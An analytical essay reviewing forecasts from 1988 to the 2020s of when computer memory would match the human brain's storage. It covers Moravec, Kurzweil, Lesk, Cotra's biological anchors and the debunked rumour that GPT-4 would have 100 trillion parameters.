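Computer memory has become cheaper at a fairly steady pace for decades, so anyone who knows how much a brain stores can calculate when a computer will store as much. Several forecasters made this calculation, or a similar one, between 1988 and 2005. Their targets ranged from Landauer's 125 megabytes to 100 terabytes, and those who chose bigger targets gave later dates. A 2020 report used the size of the genome instead, and a 2021 rumour held that a language model would have as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

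### Two answers in 1988

In 1988, Merkle reasoned that if people remember only about a billion bits, as Landauer had estimated, a device with human abilities might need "little more hardware than we now have", provided that engineers knew how to organize it. He also saw a downward trend in the estimates, from von Neumann's 10^20 bits through the synapse counts to Landauer's 10^9, and concluded that human abilities were "more approachable than we had thought". But these figures measure different quantities, so the drop does not show that estimates of any one quantity were falling.

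Merkle also left out speed when he went from memory to hardware. In the same year, 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computation a brain performs. According to his later summary in *The Universal Robot*, a computer would need a billion operations per second to detect edges and motion as well as one human retina does. This was the power of a Cray 2, then one of the world's leading supercomputers. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain gave ten trillion operations per second, or ten thousand Crays. Merkle, by contrast, thought that existing hardware was nearly powerful enough.

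The disagreement predates both estimates. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that his adviser in the early 1970s, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were sufficient for human-level intelligence and the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec, who was trying to make a computer see, thought the machines were far too slow and their memories far too small. Merkle's condition about organizing the hardware is a version of McCarthy's view.

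His own forecasts changed several times. In 1974 he put the brain at about a trillion operations per second and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could wire together a million of Intel's new microprocessors within ten years. By the end of the decade nobody had started such a project, and he expected a suitable supercomputer in about 20 years. In the mid-1980s he raised the requirement to ten trillion operations and expected a $10,000 computer to meet it around 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it again, to 100 trillion, but the price of computing had fallen faster than he had assumed, which roughly offset the increase, so he still expected a $1,000 computer to meet it by about 2030.

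### A byte per synapse and a megabyte per MIPS

Moravec (1998) added memory to the calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He measured speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). The retina makes about ten million edge and motion detections per second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS.

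To estimate memory, he assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses has "one byte's worth" of distinguishable states, which gives 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. Wickman later did the same multiplication.

Moravec noticed that computers throughout their history had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. His estimates of the brain's memory and processing speed have the same ratio, and he took this as a sign that both were about right.

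The agreement is weaker than it looks, because Moravec chose one byte per synapse without measuring it. Bartol and colleagues later found 4.7 bits per synapse, which would give 59 terabytes and fit the ratio almost as well. Landauer's 125 megabytes would give about a millionth of a megabyte per MIPS. The brain matches the ratio only if memory means raw capacity, and Moravec gave no reason why a robot would need that much memory rather than just enough to hold what the brain has learned.

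Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS (100 trillion instructions per second) before 2030, and his forecast of speed has held up well. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, performs about 100 trillion simple arithmetic operations per second. These operations are not quite the same as the instructions Moravec counted, but they are close enough for an order-of-magnitude comparison. The ratio of one megabyte of memory per MIPS, however, no longer holds. The card has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less than that ratio would require.

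Moravec also reported that many AI researchers scoffed at his dates and expected the work to take a few centuries. His dates have held up much better than their estimate. But the language models that now write, program and prove theorems run mostly in data centres, and a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes, a fiftieth of his memory target.

### All human memory on disk and tape

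In *How Much Information Is There In the World?* (1997), Michael Lesk, a computer scientist at the company where Landauer worked, asked whether the world's storage devices could hold everything that people remember. He averaged five of Landauer's results, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.4 billion bits, and got 227 megabytes per person. He estimated the total for six billion people at about 1,200 petabytes, which corresponds to rounding the average to 200 megabytes.

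He compared this with an industry forecast that 1998 storage sales would include 315 petabytes of magnetic disk, about a quarter of all human memory, and 12,000 petabytes of tape, ten times as much as all human memory. The tape figure looks doubtful, since two experts Lesk cites estimated that only 200 petabytes of tape were sold in 1995. Even at that rate, six years of tape production would have been enough to hold all human memory.

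Lesk's second estimate doesn't agree with his first. He wrote that people take in and remember about a byte per second, and multiplied by two billion seconds to get 2 gigabytes for a lifetime. Landauer had used two bits per second and counted only waking hours. The mistake didn't affect Lesk's argument, because 2 gigabytes also fitted on a laptop.

A larger estimate of brain storage would have changed his answer. At Moravec's 100 terabytes each, six billion people would need 6 × 10^23 bytes, about 48,000 times the storage forecast to be sold in 1998.

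Lesk's conclusion that machines could store "everything that everyone remembers" holds if Landauer's figure is right. Soon afterwards, *How Much Information?*, from the Berkeley School of Information Management, put the world's yearly output of print, film, optical and magnetic content at 1.5 billion gigabytes, or 250 megabytes per person. By these estimates, people were recording about as much each year as they remembered. Lesk's forecast was safer than the others because it was only about storage, not about machines thinking. He predicted that the hard part would be selecting and searching the stored material and judging its quality.

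### Kurzweil's ten million chunks

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), estimated memory from expertise. He put the knowledge of an expert at about 100,000 "chunks", such as the board positions a chess master recognises or the meanings of the words Shakespeare used. If this is 1 per cent of everything a person knows, the total is ten million chunks. He then allowed a million bits per chunk, a figure that he based on his own experience of designing pattern-recognition systems:

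10^7 chunks × 10^6 bits = 10^13 bits, or 1.25 terabytes

A million bits is a lot for one chunk. A chessboard has 64 squares, and each is either empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so 237 bits are enough to record any position. Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate for English is about 312 bits per word, including its meaning. At 312 bits per chunk, Kurzweil's ten million chunks would take 3 billion bits, which is within the range of Landauer's results. Kurzweil's total reaches 1.25 terabytes almost entirely because he assumes a million bits per chunk. A recognition system might need that many bits to identify a face from any angle, but it would use much of the same information for every face, and Kurzweil counts that information again each time.

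He also estimated that modelling every connection between neurons, with its chemistry, would take about 10,000 bits per connection and 10^18 bits in all, or 125 petabytes. This is 100,000 times his first figure and assumes about 2,000 times as much information per synapse as Bartol and colleagues measured.

Kurzweil gave a date only for the smaller figure. Based on the semiconductor industry's projections, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^13 bits (1.25 terabytes) of fast memory by around 2018. New memory cost very roughly $8 per gigabyte that year, so $1,000 bought about 125 gigabytes, a tenth of what he expected. Even in 2023, when memory was unusually cheap at around $2 per gigabyte, 1.25 terabytes would have cost about $2,500. He expected the software to take about a decade longer than the hardware, which puts human-level machines at around 2030.

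Of all the targets, Kurzweil's 1.25 terabytes is the closest to the size of current language models. The match looks like luck, because he assigned a million bits to each thing a person knows, while a large model reaches that size by storing far more facts than a person knows, at a few bits per parameter.

### The genome as a parameter count

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report was the most detailed forecast of this kind. She used several "anchors" from biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. According to a summary by the research institute Epoch AI, one anchor assumes a network with the processing power of the human brain and as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. It then uses scaling laws, measured relationships between a network's size, training and performance,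 to estimate how much data the network needs. It also assumes that each piece of data is an episode lasting several years.

The genome's storage capacity is easier to establish than the brain's. One copy has about three billion pairs of chemical letters, and each pair is one of four kinds, so it takes two bits to record. Smith's figure of 5.8 × 10^9 bits equals 725 megabytes, so this anchor implies about 725 million parameters. People inherit two copies, but these are so similar that the second adds little information.

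The reasoning is that evolution adjusted the genome over many generations roughly as training adjusts parameters, and that the result is a set of instructions for growing a brain that can learn. This is not an estimate of anything a person remembers. Moravec had used the genome's size differently, as a sign that most of what the brain does must come from learning.

Equating a byte with a parameter is a convention. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 725 million parameters could memorize only 2.6 billion bits, less than half of the genome. This doesn't refute the anchor, because the model doesn't need to reproduce the genome, but it shows that a parameter and a byte don't store the same amount of information. With one parameter per synapse, the network would have been about 140,000 times as large.

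Training a network under this anchor takes an enormous amount of computation if each example lasts several years, because the network needs to see many of them. Size was not an obstacle, since OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model that came out in the same year as Cotra's report, had 175 billion parameters, 240 times as many as the genome has bytes.

Cotra's main forecast, which combined all the anchors, centred on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reports a finding that she had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, which combines companies' spending on chips, the computation each dollar buys, the length of training runs, and the reduction in computation needed because of new algorithms. Alexander credits Cotra with predicting that larger networks would keep improving, but writes that a date in the 2050s "no longer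 seems plausible". The number of bytes in the genome played no part in that error, and a forecaster with exactly the right size target but the wrong growth rate would still have been decades late.

### The rumour about GPT-4

In August 2021 Cerebras, which makes very large AI chips, announced a system that could run networks with 120 trillion parameters. Future Timeline's *World's first brain-scale AI solution* (2021) put the human brain at an estimated 100 trillion synapses and the largest AI clusters at about 1 per cent of that, or a trillion "synapse equivalents, called parameters". Tom's Hardware's *World's Largest Chip Unlocks Brain-Sized AI Models With Cerebras CS-2* described the new system as "beating out" the brain's synapses.

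Will Knight's *Wired* article *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible* quoted Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, as saying, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters". Feldman added that it would not be ready for several years. He didn't say in the article that OpenAI had chosen the number to match the brain, but his company's publicity made the comparison obvious. He also said that nobody had yet trained a model as large as his system could run. Cerebras had tested the system with made-up parameters.

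*GPT-4*, from the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, describes how its writer helped spread the claim. In September 2021 he published an article whose title said that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters, without Feldman's "about", and it got 100,000 views. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied the number at an online meeting soon afterwards, and the writer reported the denial in April 2022. But the claim spread furthest after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when two pictures comparing the sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-4 got five million views on Twitter. Futurism reported that Altman called the figure "complete bullshit" in an interview around the start of 2023.

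Some readers inferred dates directly from the number. One person on OpenAI's community forum, in a post called *Rumor*, wrote that if the claim was true, people could expect superhuman intelligence within a few years, though their own calculations from energy use and transistor counts kept giving 2040 for parity with the brain.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and has never published its size. Most outside estimates were around a trillion parameters, a hundredth of the rumoured figure and perhaps 1 per cent of the brain's synapse count. GPT-4 was nonetheless much more capable than GPT-3, an advance that many people had associated with brain-sized networks.

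A model with 100 trillion parameters would also have lacked enough training text. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* cited DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla as evidence that smaller networks trained on more data can perform well. DeepMind recommended about 20 tokens of text per parameter. At that ratio, a model with 100 trillion parameters would need 2,000 trillion tokens, about 130 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024.

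### What the choice of target does to the date

From 125 megabytes to a petabyte is a factor of 8 million, which is 23 doublings:

log₂(8,000,000) = 22.9

If affordable memory doubles every two years, a forecaster who sets the target at a petabyte will predict a date about 46 years later than one who sets it at 125 megabytes, even if they agree about everything else. The next table extends the calculation to the other targets. It uses Merkle's assumption that computers in 1988 had roughly enough memory to hold 125 megabytes.

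| Target | Source of the figure | Doublings after 125 MB | Year, doubling every two years | Year, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 megabytes | Landauer, used by Merkle | 0 | 1988 | 1988 |
| 1.25 terabytes | Kurzweil, from chunks | 13.3 | 2015 | 2001 |
| 100 terabytes | Moravec | 19.6 | 2027 | 2008 |
| 1 petabyte | Salk Institute press release | 22.9 | 2034 | 2011 |
| 125 petabytes | Kurzweil, from connections | 29.9 | 2048 | 2018 |

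The forecast date also depends on the growth rate. Halving the doubling time brings the date for reaching a petabyte forward by 23 years, half as much as lowering the target to 125 megabytes does.

Kurzweil argued that errors in the target hardly matter when growth is this fast. He wrote that if he had underestimated the computation needed by a factor of a thousand, the delay would be only about eight years, and a factor of a million would mean a delay of fifteen. At that rate, a factor of 8 million would mean a delay of about 17 years. But his rate assumes that growth keeps accelerating. Within 13 years, his forecast for memory was too optimistic by a factor of ten, and slower growth makes the delay from any error longer.

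### When the storage arrived

In Lesk's table, disk space cost $100 per gigabyte in 1998, so Landauer's 125 megabytes would have cost $12.50, and $1,000 would have bought 80 times as much space. The other targets were far too expensive for a household then, but most no longer were by 2016, when a large home drive held 8 terabytes.

| Amount | Disk | Fast memory |
|---|---|---|
| 125 megabytes | $12.50 in 1998 | in supercomputers by 1990, in ordinary home computers by about 2000 |
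| 1.25 terabytes | $125,000 in 1998, a sixth of one home drive in 2016 | roughly the size of the largest supercomputers' memory in 1998 |
| 100 terabytes | $10 million in 1998, 13 home drives in 2016 | IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer, due for completion around 2005 |
| 1 petabyte | $100 million in 1998, 125 home drives in 2016 | Japan's K computer, 2011 |

Machines did not acquire human abilities on any of these dates. Around 1990, when supercomputers could hold Landauer's total in fast memory, good programs could read most printed and typewritten text. By 1998, when enough disk space to store that total cost about as much as a meal, people were dictating to personal computers, and IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997. Computers with 100 terabytes or a petabyte of fast memory mostly ran physical simulations. In 2004, Moravec judged that his own company's self-steering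 vehicles had about as much brainpower as a guppy.

Some of the delay came from AI researchers' limited access to powerful computers. Moravec pointed out that computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the machines available for AI research stayed at about 1 MIPS because they got cheaper instead of faster. This explanation cannot apply to disk space. GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so a single home drive could have held 22 copies of it in 2016, four years before it existed.

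### What was missing besides storage

Suppose that someone in 1988 had wanted to train a language model just large enough to hold Landauer's total. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it needs about 280 million parameters. With Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, its training text has 5.6 billion tokens, and training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token:

6 × (2.8 × 10^8) × (5.6 × 10^9) = 9.4 × 10^18 operations

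A Cray 2, at a billion operations per second, would have needed about 300 years for the computation. The graphics card of 2025 could finish it in a little over a day, running at full speed throughout.

The text would also have been hard to obtain. It comes to about 25 gigabytes, which is 200 times Landauer's total, or 25,000 books at the megabyte per book that Lesk assumed. Few digital collections were that large in 1988. No one had the method either, because Google researchers did not publish the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models use, until 2017.

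The finished model would still be far from what Merkle had in mind. On Li's fitted line between model size and factual knowledge, 280 million parameters correspond to a score of about 15 per cent on his obscure questions. Most people would score lower, but they can follow an argument, learn a new job and notice when they don't know something, all of which language models of this size do badly. Merkle's claim was conditional on knowing the right organization, so the failure of one design doesn't refute it.

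The amount of storage a machine uses is also a poor guide to what it can do. A program of a few hundred bytes can multiply any two ten-digit numbers. A table of all the answers would give the same results, but it would have 10^20 entries and take up about 830,000 petabytes. Someone who measured the table would greatly overestimate the storage that multiplication requires.

Li discusses the "Densing Law", a 2025 finding by Huang and colleagues that the ability of language models per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. He adds that a 7-billion-parameter model in 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on general tests. That tenfold gain in three years is one doubling every 11 months, much slower than the law, but at either rate ability has risen greatly without any increase in size. A forecaster who took the 70-billion-parameter model as a fixed storage target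 in 2023 would, by 2026, have overestimated the storage needed for the same ability tenfold.

Facts do not follow this law. If they did, scores on Li's questions at a given model size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points per month. Across 100 models with known release dates, they rose by 0.13 points per month, which could be chance. Li explains the difference by dividing a model's parameters among facts, language and procedures such as reasoning. Better methods can make the procedures more compact, but a founding year that cannot be deduced still takes about 9 bits to store.

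This makes Merkle's guess look better for reasoning than for knowledge. It also points to a narrower use for storage estimates, where they work well. Li, for example, cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters if the model saw each fact 100 times. In this case, the amount to store, the storage method and the test of success all apply to the same system.

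Even for facts, a machine can look up what it hasn't stored. Li cites a 2023 study which found that language models are unreliable on less popular facts, and that retrieving a document works when the model's own memory fails. A model with a search engine can use the whole web as storage, however many parameters it has. People use libraries and telephones in the same way, but none of the brain estimates includes these.

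It is unclear how much the most capable models have grown since 2023, because the leading companies do not publish their sizes. Outsiders usually infer a model's size from its price and speed, a method that Li estimates is uncertain by more than a factor of two. His own method is even less precise, as his changing estimates for GPT-5.5 show. The evidence that ability has grown faster than size therefore comes mainly from models with published parameters, and some of the recent progress in the most capable models may still come from larger networks.

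### The case for using the brain as a yardstick

The oldest argument for such forecasts is that brains exist. Kurzweil quotes the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, who called the brain "an existence proof that a certain arrangement of matter can produce mind". The brain uses a modest amount of matter and energy, so human-level intelligence cannot require a machine the size of a city. This argument supports the claim that such machines are possible, and it doesn't depend on an estimate of the brain's storage in bytes.

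Size has also predicted performance better than many researchers expected, which weakens the reasonable objection to Moravec's and Cotra's forecasts that making a network larger would achieve nothing without new ideas. Li cites a 2023 study of BLOOM, a family of language models of different sizes, in which size accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in accuracy on rare facts. He also found that, in models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicted knowledge much better than the number used at one time, as one would expect if the parameters work as a store. But these results come from language models, and extending them to brains requires a conversion from synapses to parameters that nobody has measured.

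On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky defended Cotra's approach as a way of "bounding, not pinpointing" dates. On this reading, if computing power will pass even the most demanding estimates within the century, human-level machines are likely at some point before it does. Karnofsky also predicted that the first AI models comparable in "size" to the brain would arrive in the coming decade or so. Counted at one parameter per synapse, no published model is that large yet. The interval around Li's highest estimate extends to 17 trillion parameters, a sixth of the number needed.

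The synapse count has worked reasonably well as an upper bound. Models with perhaps 1 to 5 per cent as many parameters as the brain has synapses already store more facts than any person and can do much intellectual work. This suggests that those abilities need fewer than 10^14 parameters, but it doesn't show how many a machine needs to see, balance and use its hands as well as people do. Landauer's figure of 125 megabytes would have been a poor bound because it seems too low. Nobody has built a model that small with anything like a person's range.

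Storage estimates are most useful for brain emulation, a simulation that copies a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. The copy has to record the state of the brain, including parts that hold no memories, so raw capacity is the right quantity. Recording the wiring and strengths of 10^14 connections takes about 410 terabytes, and Kurzweil's allowance for chemical detail raises this to 125 petabytes. He also thought that emulating individual neurons would take 1,000 times as much computation as reproducing the brain's functions.

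At 410 terabytes, the data would have fitted on 52 home drives from 2016. At 125 petabytes, it would take 15,625, which a large company could afford. Getting the data is much harder. Denk estimated that the images researchers would need to work out the connections would take up about 200,000 petabytes, and nobody knows whether images alone would reveal the strength of each synapse accurately enough for the copy to behave like the original.
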